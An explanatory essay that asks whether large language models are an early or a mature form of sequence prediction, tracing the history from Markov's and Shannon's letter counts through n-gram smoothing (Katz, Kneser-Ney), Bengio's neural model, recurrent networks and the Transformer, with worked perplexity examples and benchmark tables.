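# Are Large Language Models an Early or a Mature Form of Sequence Prediction?

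## What sequence prediction is, and what "early" and "mature" can mean

Large language models (LLMs) are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write by predicting the next piece of a text, adding it to what is already there, and predicting again. The mathematician Andrey Markov worked on a version of this task in 1913, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took it up in 1948, but models that do it well enough to write working software are only a few years old. Calling LLMs "mature" means that they are a late stage of an old technique and that most of its gains have already been made, while calling them "early" means that they are the start of a new technique and that most of its gains are still to come.

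The two readings lead to very different forecasts. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes two futures and rules out neither. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, published the essay in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In one future, "we're just getting started". Language models had gone in five years from writing barely coherent paragraphs to doing mathematics at the level of an early PhD student, and in a few more years they might surpass human experts at most paid mental work. In the other, growth lasts another year or two before developers reach the limit of what language models can do. The models keep getting cheaper and faster and appear in more products, which is a big deal but does not change the future of humanity.

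### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words that came before. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, show how the chain rule of probability turns those next-word probabilities into a probability for a whole text:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

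The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact for every model, from a table of letter counts to the newest LLM, but models differ in how they estimate each factor. Counting what followed each complete history will not work, because people keep writing new sentences and even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. The simplest solution is the n-gram model, which uses only the last n−1 words. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one.

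Suppose a corpus consists of three phrases, "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". The word "the" occurs three times and "cat" follows it twice, so a bigram model has P(cat | the) = 2/3 and P(dog | the) = 1/3. "Sat" and "ran" each have probability 1/2 after "cat", and "sat" has probability 1 after "dog". Every phrase starts with "the", so "the" has probability 1 as the first word. The chain rule then gives P(the cat sat) = 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

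The surprise of a word is −log₂ of its probability, in bits. Here "cat" after "the" carries 0.58 bits of surprise and "dog" 1.58, while a word that was certain to come carries none. The phrase "the cat sat" adds up to 0 + 0.58 + 1 = 1.58 bits, and the other two phrases happen to reach the same total. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per word:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

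For the toy corpus it comes to 1.58 / 3 = 0.53 bits. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as the number of equally likely options there effectively are for each word. It equals 2 to the power H, which here is 1.44. A model that ignored context and used only the frequency of each word would score 2.2 bits, a perplexity of about 4.6, so one word of context greatly improves prediction.

That score is too favorable to the bigram model because it comes from the same text that supplied the counts. On new text the model can fail completely. In the corpus "ran" never followed "dog", so the model assigns "the dog ran" a probability of zero, which means infinite surprise. Smoothing methods fix this by moving a little probability from sequences that occur in the data to sequences that don't. A fair score also requires testing on text the model has not seen. Jurafsky and Martin took counts from 38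 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Word frequencies alone gave a perplexity of 962, one word of context gave 170 and two words gave 109. Converting their figures to bits per word gives about 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8, so the first word of context saved about 2.5 bits and the second saved only about 0.6.

Text is partly unpredictable, so cross-entropy has a floor, which is the entropy of the source. If the toy source produces its three phrases with equal probability, no model can average below 1.58 bits per phrase, and the bigram model already reaches that floor. The floor for real English is much harder to find.

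Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity allows a fair comparison only between models with the same vocabulary, and that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on a real task such as speech recognition but does not guarantee it. Even a perplexity close to the lowest possible value therefore does not establish what a model can do.

An LLM replaces the table of counts with a neural network, which is a very large formula. Training sets the formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters. An LLM also predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Introduction*, give an example of a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. They illustrate the scale of LLMs with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text.

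Pretraining is the first, general stage of training. The network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy, called the loss. Several kinds of training follow. Instruction tuning uses the same loss on a smaller collection of requests and good replies. Preference training makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer. The newest addition, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model r1 this way, by giving an existing model hard problems and training it to do more of whatever it did when it got the answer right. The model still writes one token at a time, but its reward no longer depends on matching the next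 token of a text that somebody else wrote.

### Four senses of maturity

People who call a technique mature may mean that it is old, that it is close to a limit, that each further gain takes more resources than the last, or that its design has settled. These are often true together, which is why one word covers all four, but some can be true of a technique without the others.

Age is the number of years since the technique began. Age alone does not indicate how much improvement remains, and the starting date is hard to establish.

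Closeness to a limit is what most people have in mind when they draw an S-curve, a path of progress that starts slowly, speeds up and flattens as a limit nears. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where L is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and k the speed. Well before the midpoint the curve is almost exactly L·e^(k(t − t₀)), plain exponential growth. Now double the ceiling and move the midpoint later by one doubling time. The early stretch does not change at all. So someone who has only early data cannot tell a technique that will soon flatten from one with a far higher ceiling, however carefully they fit the curve. (The same algebra has a less comfortable side for optimists: a ceiling twice as high buys just one more doubling time of growth.)

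An independently known limit would settle whether LLMs are an early or a mature form of sequence prediction. The loss has such a limit in principle, set by the unpredictability of text. Carlini looked for a comparable limit on what the models can do and found none. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon will reach the moon, but critics of LLMs have had to rely on predictions about what the models will never do. Carlini lists several such predictions that models had already partly disproved. One was that a model can never outdo the best example in its training data, yet models trained only on chess games by weak players learned to play better than any of those players. Around 2021, Carlini himself was fairly sure that next-token training would not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He still suspects that some fundamental obstacle exists, but admits that he has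 no evidence beyond the general tendency of things to break when scaled up by many orders of magnitude. That is a weak basis for forecasting a plateau, and the absence of a known limit is also a weak basis for forecasting growth.

Returns on effort can start to fall a long way from any limit. The *Wall Street Journal* figures are a small-scale example. The second word of context improved prediction only a quarter as much as the first, yet neural networks later brought perplexity well below the 109 reached at that point. Carlini saw another possible case in GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released and which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. He feared a future in which ten times the money buys a model that is only slightly better. But in the same essay he pointed to reinforcement learning, which within the previous six months had upset a widespread belief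 that LLMs had stopped improving. Any claim about falling returns therefore needs to specify the kind of effort, since returns on one kind seemed to be falling while returns on another had barely begun to show.

It also has to specify the budget. Progress can stay fast despite falling returns as long as spending grows fast enough to make up for them. Carlini put the cost of the largest training runs at a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later, roughly a thousandfold rise. As a warning, he points to the American space program. NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1% when it began in 1958 to about 1% three years later and about 4% four years after that. Within another five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Twelve people walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody landed there again in the next fifty years. Crewed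 spaceflight stalled when it was barely a decade old, even though it had not reached a physical limit.

A design is settled when practitioners have stopped changing its basic plan. N-gram models reached that point around 2000. By then, researchers had a standard smoothing method, and controlled experiments found that popular additions to it brought only minor improvement. N-gram models were mature in both design and returns, but text prediction still had much room for improvement, as a different kind of model later showed.

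Whether LLMs look early or mature depends on which part of their design one considers. Almost all of them use some version of the Transformer, a network design from 2017, but the training recipe has changed more recently. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter draft of January 2026, listed three stages of training, ending with preference alignment. Their August draft adds reinforcement learning for reasoning to the later training. Textbooks lag behind practice, so these dates don't show when laboratories adopted the methods, but the outline of a settled subject doesn't usually need revising within the year. The contents page of the August release of *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the book that includes these chapters, lists a chapter on agents (LLMs that carry out tasks by taking actions) as "not written yet".

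### When did the technique begin?

At least six dates have a claim.

| Start | What began | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Markov counts how often a vowel or a consonant follows the letters before it | 113 years |
| 1948 | Shannon applies such counts to English words and lays the basis for measuring surprise in bits | 78 years |
| 2003 | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues publish a neural network that predicts the next word | 23 years |
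| 2017 | The Transformer appears | 9 years |
| 2019–2020 | Laboratories enlarge models deliberately, with formulas that forecast the gain | 6–7 years |
| 2024 | Reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length before they answer | 2 years |

The ages in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than fifty, though both rows are consistent with the same historical facts. Under Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has, the technique would last another century or another two years, depending on the row.

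The dates differ so much because they mark different kinds of thing. The dates 1913 and 1948 mark the start of a task and a first crude way of doing it. A task's age doesn't show how much a particular method can improve. People had been crossing oceans for thousands of years by 1955, but an engineer couldn't have used that fact to predict how much better jet airliners could get. The later dates mark a kind of model, a network design, a way of spending money and a new source of feedback. Any of these could stop producing gains while the others continued. Carlini gives the example of computers. Vacuum tubes had a physical limit, since nobody can pack a million of them into a square inch, but transistors removed that limit on computers. Someone who had dated the technique from the first tubes and called it mature would have judged tubes correctly but underestimated how much computers could improve.

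Defenders of an early date can reasonably reply that more has carried over in sequence prediction than from sailing ships to jets. Pretraining still minimizes cross-entropy, a measure from Shannon's theory. In their January draft, Jurafsky and Martin describe an LLM as "just a (much) larger version" of the n-gram and small neural models in earlier chapters, but they also call pretraining the central new idea that makes LLMs possible. In another textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) trace the idea of pretraining back decades, to the early days of deep learning, but they too credit its large-scale use on text with transforming the field. Experts can call the same component old or new, depending on whether they are describing the idea or what people managed to do with it.

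Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and inference-time scaling* supports the latest date. It places a "massive step in language model performance" at the end of 2024, when models began to use long chains of reasoning. Carlini's first future uses yet another start date. The five years of progress that make it plausible begin around 2020, with models that already used the Transformer, so they don't include the ninety years of work before Bengio's network.

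The date chosen as the technique's start also changes what counts as a limit. If the technique is next-word prediction as Shannon knew it, the unpredictability of text sets a minimum error, and we can ask how close the best models have come to it. If the technique is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, that minimum does not apply directly, and the supply of such tasks matters more. Much of the disagreement about whether the technique is young comes from this choice, and would remain even if everyone agreed on every measurement of the past five years.

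Carlini's reasons for expecting a plateau are that training data, computing power or money may run out, or that the Transformer may have a hard limit. None of these depends on the technique's age, since any of them could stop a technique that began in 2024 as easily as one that began in 1913.

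## Predicting text by counting, 1913 to about 2010

Andrey Markov had no interest in machines that write. He was extending the laws of probability from independent events, such as coin tosses, to chains in which each event depends on the one before, and in 1913 he used a poem as an illustration. He went through 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* by hand and sorted them into vowels and consonants. About 43% were vowels. But vowels made up only about 13% of the letters that came after a vowel, against 66% of those that came after a consonant. Someone who knows just the overall share of vowels faces 0.99 bits of surprise per letter about which kind comes next, and knowing the kind of the previous letter cuts that to 0.76. (Markov didn't measure surprise in bits, a unit that came 35 years later, but the calculation needs only his counts.)

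### Shannon's approximations and Chomsky's objection

In 1948 Claude Shannon used the same kind of chain to imitate English. He needed no table for letter pairs. He opened a book at random and picked a letter, turned to another page, read until that letter came up, and wrote down the letter after it. Then he repeated the procedure with the new letter. The more context he used, the more the output looked like English. He then switched to words, and a chain in which each word depended on the previous one began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Almost any three or four consecutive words could come from a real sentence, though the whole means nothing. Shannon stopped there because the next step would have taken enormous labor.

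Three years later Shannon measured how well people predict text. A volunteer guessed a passage one letter at a time and was told the right letter after each miss. The volunteer guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly on the first try. Shannon used a longer version of the game to estimate how unpredictable English is.

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought counting was the wrong approach to grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) he compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same five words in reverse order. English speakers accept the first as grammatical and reject the second. Yet presumably nobody had ever written or said either, so a model built on past frequencies would treat both as equally remote from English. He also argued that English allows dependencies over any distance. An "if" goes with a "then" however many words separate them, and such pairs can be nested,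 so no chain with a fixed memory can generate all and only the sentences of English.

The first argument holds for raw counts but not for models that generalize from them. In 2000 Fernando Pereira used newspaper text to train a model that sorts words into classes, and the model gave Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. The second argument is correct. Rosenfeld (2000) concedes in the survey *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* that a glance at any text shows the n-gram assumption to be "patently false". But a model built on a false assumption can still make useful predictions, and engineers had a task that didn't require the assumption to be true.

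### Jelinek and the speech recognizers

That task was speech recognition. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated it as a problem of inference. Given a sound signal A, the recognizer looks for the sentence S that the speaker most probably said, and by Bayes' rule this is the S that maximizes

$$P(A \mid S) \times P(S)$$

The first factor measures how well the sentence fits the sound. The second is the language model's probability for the sentence. "Ice cream" and "I scream" fit the same sound about equally well, so the choice between them depends on the language model. The model only has to rank the candidates, which doesn't require a theory of grammar. In 1977, the IBM group also introduced perplexity, a measure of how difficult a recognition task is.

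Rosenfeld dates the first significant statistical language model to 1980. Twenty years later, virtually every commercial speech recognizer used some form of n-gram model, and removing the language model made a recognizer drastically worse. Translation systems used the same formula, with the foreign sentence in place of the sound, and the language model gave higher scores to candidate translations that read like normal English.

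### Sequences that never occurred

The main difficulty was that even a large corpus contained only a tiny fraction of the possible word sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ trigrams, or three-word sequences. A corpus of 284 million words, very large for the time, can contain at most 284 million of them, or about two in a million. Most of the missing trigrams are nonsense, but a great many are ordinary English. Rosenfeld had collected every trigram in 38 million words of newspaper articles and found that a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same newspaper were not in his collection.

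In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001), Joshua Goodman, then at Microsoft Research, uses the phrase "party on Tuesday" as an example. He supposes that "party on" occurs 20 times in the training text, once before "Stan" (as in "party on Stan Chen's birthday") and never before "Tuesday". Raw counts give "Stan" a probability of 1/20, which is far too high, and "Tuesday" a probability of zero, so a speech recognizer could never output "Tuesday" there, however clearly the speaker says it. The first question for a smoothing method is how much probability to take from words like "Stan".

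A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953 gives an answer. If n_r is the number of different sequences that occur exactly r times, then a sequence seen r times should count as if it had occurred

$$\text{disc}(r) = (r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

times. Suppose a corpus of 10 million words has a million word pairs that occur once and 300,000 that occur twice. A pair seen once then counts as 2 × 300,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.6 occurrences. The probability left over for unseen pairs is n₁ divided by the size of the corpus, here 10%. So the share of things seen exactly once predicts how often something entirely new will turn up, which Goodman calls "quite an amazing and generally useful fact".

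The second question is who should receive the probability set free in this way. Slava Katz's back-off method of 1987 settles it by shortening the context. For a word w after the words u and v,

$$P_{\text{Katz}}(w \mid uv) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{disc}(C(uvw))}{C(uv)} & \text{if } C(uvw) > 0 \\[2ex] \alpha(uv)\, P_{\text{Katz}}(w \mid v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where C is a count and α a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To estimate "Tuesday" after "party on", the model sees that the trigram never occurred and falls back on how often "Tuesday" follows "on". If that pair is missing too, it falls back on how common "Tuesday" is in general.

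The last step goes wrong for a word like "Francisco". It is fairly common in American newspapers, so Katz's method makes it a fairly likely word after "on", or after any other word it has never followed. But "Francisco" is common only because "San Francisco" is. Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney, whose method dates from the mid-1990s, replaced the frequency of a word with the number of different words that it follows. They also simplified the first step by subtracting one fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from every count. In the version that Goodman favors, the estimate for a word w after a word v is

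$$P_{\text{KN}}(w \mid v) = \frac{\max(C(vw) - D,\, 0)}{C(v)} + \lambda(v)\,\frac{N(w)}{\sum_{w'} N(w')}$$

Here N(w) is the number of different words that come before w in the training text, and λ(v) spreads the probability that the discount took away.

Suppose that "Francisco" and "Tuesday" each occur 1,000 times in the 10-million-word corpus. "Francisco" follows only "San", while "Tuesday" follows 400 different words, and the corpus has two million different word pairs in all. The word "rainy" occurs 100 times and is followed by 40 different words, but never by "Francisco" or "Tuesday". With D = 0.75, the discount takes 0.75 from the count of each of the 40 pairs, so λ = 0.75 × 40 / 100 = 0.3. If the model shared this 0.3 by ordinary frequency, "Francisco" and "Tuesday" would each get 0.3 × 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 3 in 100,000. Under Kneser-Ney smoothing, "Tuesday" gets 0.3 × 400 / 2,000,000,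 or 6 in 100,000, which makes it 400 times as likely as "Francisco" to follow "rainy".

The formula also adds the two terms together for every word, whereas Katz's method uses the shorter context only if the word never appeared after the longer one. In *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (1998), Stanley Chen and Goodman tested the main methods on several corpora and many sizes of training set, and versions of Kneser-Ney performed best throughout. Methods that only back off did badly on sequences seen once or twice, because a count that low gives a poor estimate and these methods don't use the shorter context to correct it.

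Longer n-grams are more likely to have a count of one, so Katz's method performs best at about three words and then gets worse. With Kneser-Ney smoothing, longer contexts helped or at least did no harm, up to 20 words. An engineer who knew only Katz's method could reasonably have concluded from experiments that prediction by counting works best with trigrams, when the decline beyond three words was due to the smoothing method.

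### One bit of progress

By 2001 researchers had published many other improvements to the trigram model, usually testing each one alone and often against a weak baseline. Goodman rebuilt the main ones and combined them. A cache raises the probability of words that have already appeared in the document. Clustering puts similar words into classes, so that "party on Wednesday" counts as evidence for "party on Tuesday". Skipping leaves out one word of the context, which lets a model trained on "Show Stan a good time" predict the end of "Show John a good". Sentence mixtures keep separate statistics for different types of sentence, such as stock market reports and general news. Goodman added five-word sequences and Kneser-Ney smoothing, trained the combined model on 100,000 to 284 million words of business news, and compared it with a trigram model that used Katz smoothing.

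On the smallest training set, perplexity fell by 50%, which equals the one bit in the report's title. On the largest, it fell by 41%, or 38% with punctuation removed. These are large reductions by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, under which 5% rarely matters in practice, 10 to 20% is noteworthy, and 30% over a good baseline is rare. The gains also overlapped little. On the largest set, the separate improvements add up to about 0.9 bits, and the combined model achieved about 0.8.

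Longer contexts, on the other hand, helped little. With 100,000 words of training text, performance levelled off at three-word sequences. Using the full 284 million words, almost 3,000 times as much text, raised that limit by only a few words. Going from four-word to five-word sequences saved 0.06 bits per word, six-word sequences saved another 0.02 and seven-word sequences another 0.01, but longer sequences saved nothing more.

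Among the other techniques, clustering gained about 0.2 bits on the smallest training set and 0.1 on the largest, which makes sense because it compensates for scarce data. The gain from sentence mixtures grew with the training set, from about 0.1 bits to nearly 0.3, and Goodman thought their potential had been only partly explored. So progress had not quite stopped in 2001, even on the measure researchers cared about most.

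Practical results were much weaker. The combined model, without its cache, reduced the recognizer's word errors by 8.9%. Goodman left out the cache because it stores the recognizer's own output, including mistakes, and did not reduce errors. The experiment may understate what was possible, because the model only chose among 100 candidate transcripts that the recognizer had already produced for each utterance, and even perfect choices would have left about half of the errors. But Goodman estimated that the full model would be roughly 32 times the size of a standard trigram model. He could test it only by reading the test text first and storing just the counts needed for that text, which no product could do.

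Goodman titled one section of his report "All hope abandon, ye who enter here" and called it a cynical diatribe. In it he argued that there was no hope of practical reductions in word errors, and that trigrams remained standard because "no improvements justify the cost". He based this partly on how improvements are measured. Cutting perplexity from 100 to 90 is a 10% reduction, but only 2% when measured in bits, from 6.64 to 6.49. Goodman suspected that word errors track the change in bits, though he admitted he had little evidence. He also accused the field of creating an illusion of progress by repeatedly beating the plain trigram without checking whether a five-gram or a cache would have done as well. He saw some hope in compressing models, adapting them to new subjects and finding new uses for them. He thought basic research could continue, but expected no large practical effect from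 it.

### Two trillion words

Machine translation soon became an important new use for language models. It required a model of fluent text in the target language, and Google had text from the web to train one. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens, about 7,000 times Goodman's largest corpus. The models held up to 300 billion different n-grams, which Google had to spread over many machines.

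At that size even Kneser-Ney smoothing became a burden, and the Google team replaced it with a method called Stupid Backoff. If the full sequence occurs in the data, its score is its relative frequency. If it doesn't, the model drops the first word of the context, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty. In a patent application under the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) allow this penalty to be a single constant. With a penalty of 0.4, an unseen "party on Tuesday" scores 0.4 times the relative frequency of "Tuesday" after "on". The method applies no discount and doesn't make the scores add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities and can't give a proper perplexity. They still work for translation, because a translation system only has to compare the scores of its candidates. Brants and colleagues report that the quality of this crude method approaches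 that of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the training data grow. The smoothing methods developed over two decades had compensated for a shortage of text, so they lost much of their advantage once there was enough of it.

More data kept helping. Schwenk (2008), writing about translation, says Google's entries in public evaluations powerfully demonstrated what doubling the size of a language model can do, and notes that training on billions of words had already become standard. But if each doubling brings a similar gain, each gain takes twice as much new text as the one before, so the tenth doubling takes 512 times as much as the first.

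### The plateau from inside

Practitioners had predicted the levelling-off. Rosenfeld wrote in 2000 that improvement was "beginning to asymptote", and that the models then in use were unlikely to get much better even if online text kept growing exponentially. He cited an informal estimate from IBM that bigram models stop improving after several hundred million words and trigram models after a few billion. Google's corpus was several hundred times the larger figure and still proved useful. This does not refute the estimate, because IBM's figures were for a fixed length of context, whereas a larger corpus makes longer sequences worth counting. The figures also came from speech recognition, while Google worked on translation. Rosenfeld's broader forecast looks too pessimistic for translation, but he was right that more text would not turn n-grams into a different kind of tool.

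He was also right that the limit came from the models. In the 1980s the IBM group had repeated Shannon's guessing experiments to find out what their models were missing, and other researchers followed. People beat the models by a wide margin, apparently by using grammar, common sense and knowledge of the subject. So researchers at the time knew that text could be predicted far better than their best systems predicted it, and hardly anyone could have thought the plateau meant the task was finished.

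They were much less sure about the remedy. Jelinek, who had done more than anyone to establish counting, told a workshop in 1995 that the field had to "put language back into language modeling". Rosenfeld agreed and proposed building linguists' knowledge into the models. For example, a human expert could put "Tuesday" in the same class as the other weekdays when there was too little data to show that it belonged there. He admitted that most attempts to add linguistic structure had so far had only modest success.

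Elsewhere in his survey, Rosenfeld came closer to what later happened. He pointed out that most language models treat a vocabulary as a list of unrelated entries, in which BANK is no closer to LOAN than it is to BRAZIL. As a result, a model can't apply what it learns about one word to similar words. Rosenfeld suspected that a much smaller number of dimensions could describe how words are related. He listed the search for those dimensions as one of three promising directions, along with grammars that link words at a distance and models that score whole sentences at once.

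A comparison with later systems suggests that this problem of representation was more serious than any shortage of text. Google's largest n-gram models of 2007 were trained on two trillion words, about an eighth as much text as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and stored about three quarters as many n-grams as Llama has parameters. If they had lacked only text, two trillion words should have been enough for them to hold a conversation, but no n-gram model could. Representation is not the only difference, because training a neural network also takes far more computation per word than counting does.

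Goodman had already compared his count-based models with an early example of the alternative, a small neural network that Yoshua Bengio's group had built in 2000. The network turned each word into 30 learned numbers, so that what it learned about one word could also apply to similar words. Goodman obtained the group's data and ran his models on the same split of training and test text.

| Model | Perplexity |
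|---|---|
| Trigram with simple smoothing | 350.6 |
| Trigram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 316 |
| Six-gram with word classes | 271 |
| Neural network combined with a trigram | 258 |
| Goodman's best count-based model for this test | 254.6 |

Goodman's counting model still did better than the neural network, but by a margin he called meaningless. He also noticed that Bengio's group had combined the network with a trigram model much weaker than the Kneser-Ney version, and that the network would probably have come out ahead with a stronger one. His own model was the product of twenty years of refinement by a whole field, yet it only narrowly beat a simple first attempt. In a passage he had marked in the margin as boring details, Goodman judged neural networks "a very promising area of research".

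## From neural networks to today's models, 2003 to 2026

The neural network that Goodman judged promising in 2001 kept no table of counts. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) described it in full in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. If the training text contains the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom", an n-gram model learns almost nothing from it about "A dog was running in a room", because the two sentences share only the word "in". Yet the second sentence should become nearly as likely as the first, because each of its words plays the same role as its counterpart.

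### Words that share evidence

Bengio's network stores a vector, here a list of 30 to 100 numbers, for every word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word it looks up the vectors of the last few words, joins them into one long list x, and computes a score for each word in the vocabulary:

$$y = b + Wx + U \tanh(d + Hx)$$

The letters b, d, W, U and H stand for adjustable numbers, and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

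$$P(w_t = i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The vectors start out random. Training adjusts them along with the rest of the network to raise the probability of the words that actually come next. "Cat" and "dog" occur in similar places, so they end up with similar vectors. Similar vectors produce similar predictions, so training on one sentence about a cat also makes many sentences about dogs more likely.

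This removed the representation problem Rosenfeld had described, and it made longer contexts practical, because the network grows only in proportion to its vocabulary and context length. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312. The network reached 276, and averaging its predictions with those of a trigram model lowered this to 252. The network also improved when it had four words of context instead of two, but the n-gram models did not.

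The main obstacle was the computation required. Five training passes through 14 million words of news took three weeks on 40 processors, and the improvement in perplexity was smaller, from 117 to 109. Nearly all the computation went into scoring every word in the vocabulary at every step. Bengio and colleagues had replaced counts of word sequences with a neural network, but they kept the chain rule, the goal of assigning high probability to real text, and a short window of fixed length.

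The window went next. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, used a network that reads one word at a time and combines it with its own internal state from the step before:

$$s(t) = f\big(U\,w(t) + V\,s(t-1)\big)$$

Here w(t) is the current word, U and V are tables of learned numbers, and f is a function like tanh that keeps values within a fixed range. Because each state depends on the previous one, any earlier word can in principle influence the current state. Nine years after Goodman's diatribe, Mikolov's group still questioned whether the field had made significant progress beyond simple n-grams.

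Mikolov and colleagues combined a recurrent network with a smoothed 5-gram model and compared the pair with the 5-gram model alone. Perplexity fell by 19% with 200,000 words of training text, 22% with a million and 29% with 6.4 million. The growing gain was encouraging because clustering, the older way to share evidence between similar words, had helped less as the text grew. A mixture with three networks that kept learning during the test cut a speech recognizer's word error rate from 13.5% to 11.1%. In another test, networks trained on 5.4 million words of well-chosen speech transcripts did about as well as an n-gram model built from more than 1.3 billion words. Mikolov and colleagues took this as proof that more text was not the only way to improve language models.

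Recurrent networks had two weaknesses. First, simple ones lost information about earlier words in practice, so adding a cache of recent words still improved their predictions. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, reduced this problem by adding learned gates that control what the state keeps. Second, recurrent networks were slow. The state after the thousandth word depends on the state after the 999th, so a computer has to process a text in order, even in training, when the whole text is available from the start.

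### Attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google removed that dependence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, a network with no running state. Each word draws information directly from other words through an operation called attention, which earlier networks had used to supplement recurrence.

Take the words "The dogs in the park". Whatever comes next, a verb should agree with "dogs", three words back, and not with "park". For every word, the network computes three vectors from the word's current one. The query represents what information is useful at this position, the key represents what kind of information the word carries, and the value is the information itself. To update "park", the network multiplies its query with the key of each word, number by number, and adds up the products. This yields one score per word. Suppose "dogs" scores 3, "park"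 itself 1 and the other three words 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 78% for "dogs", 11% for "park" and 4% for each of the rest. The new vector at "park" is the average of the five values with those weights, so it now consists mostly of information about "dogs", and the network can prefer "are" to "is". For all words at once, the operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

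where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that one word takes all the weight and training stalls.

The original Transformer ran eight such operations side by side in each layer and stacked several layers. Attention ignores word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each vector to mark its position. When generating text, the model also blocks attention to later words, so each prediction still depends only on what came before. The Transformer kept word vectors, softmax and left-to-right prediction from earlier models. Attention can link Chomsky's "if" and "then" in one step, however far apart they are within the model's window. This takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons between words.

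In return, a computer can process all the positions of a training text at once. Training the larger of two models took three and a half days on eight graphics processors. That model beat the best earlier result by 2 points on the standard score for English-to-German translation, with less than a third of the computation.

Few people foresaw what the Transformer would lead to. In April 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history based on interviews with 19 researchers in language processing. Ellie Pavlick, of Brown University, remembered a workshop at which one of the Transformer's designers stressed how little the model owed to any insight about language, which Jelinek had wanted models to use more in 1995. Most of the workshop audience thought the model was all hacks. Thomas McCoy's research team considered looking into Transformers that summer but decided they were "clearly just a flash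 in the pan".

### One benchmark from 2013 to 2021

Counting models and Transformers have been measured on the same test. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) released about 0.8 billion words of news text, with a fixed vocabulary of 793,471 words and a fixed test set so that new methods could be compared with old ones, and reported the first results. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) added results for large LSTMs, and *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) added results for a Transformer. The figure for Transformer-XL, a 2019 variant that carries information from one stretch of text to the next, comes from its paper's abstract, as reprinted in *HLM-Cite* (2024).

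| Year | Model | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 67.6 | 6.08 |
| 2013 | Recurrent network with n-gram features | 51.3 | 5.68 |
| 2013 | Several models combined | 43.8 | 5.45 |
| 2016 | Single LSTM | 30.0 | 4.91 |
| 2016 | Ten LSTMs combined with a count-based model | 23.7 | 4.57 |
| 2018 | Single Transformer | 23.0 | 4.52 |
| 2019 | Transformer-XL | 21.8 | 4.45 |

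Count-based models had little room left to improve. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) reported that extending the smoothed model from five words to eight lowered perplexity only from 67.6 to 62.9, or 0.1 bits. Neural networks improved by 1.6 bits in six years, twice Goodman's gain from combining every refinement he could find, though on different text.

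About 70% of that gain came before the Transformer. Recurrent networks had saved almost 1.2 bits, and switching from the best single LSTM to the 2018 Transformer, both with about a billion parameters, saved another 0.4. A combination of LSTMs had already come within 0.05 bits of the Transformer. So a forecaster looking at perplexity on this benchmark in 2019 had little reason to single out the Transformer as the design that would change the field. Its main advantage was that it could use far more text and hardware, which hardly shows in a test with a fixed training set.

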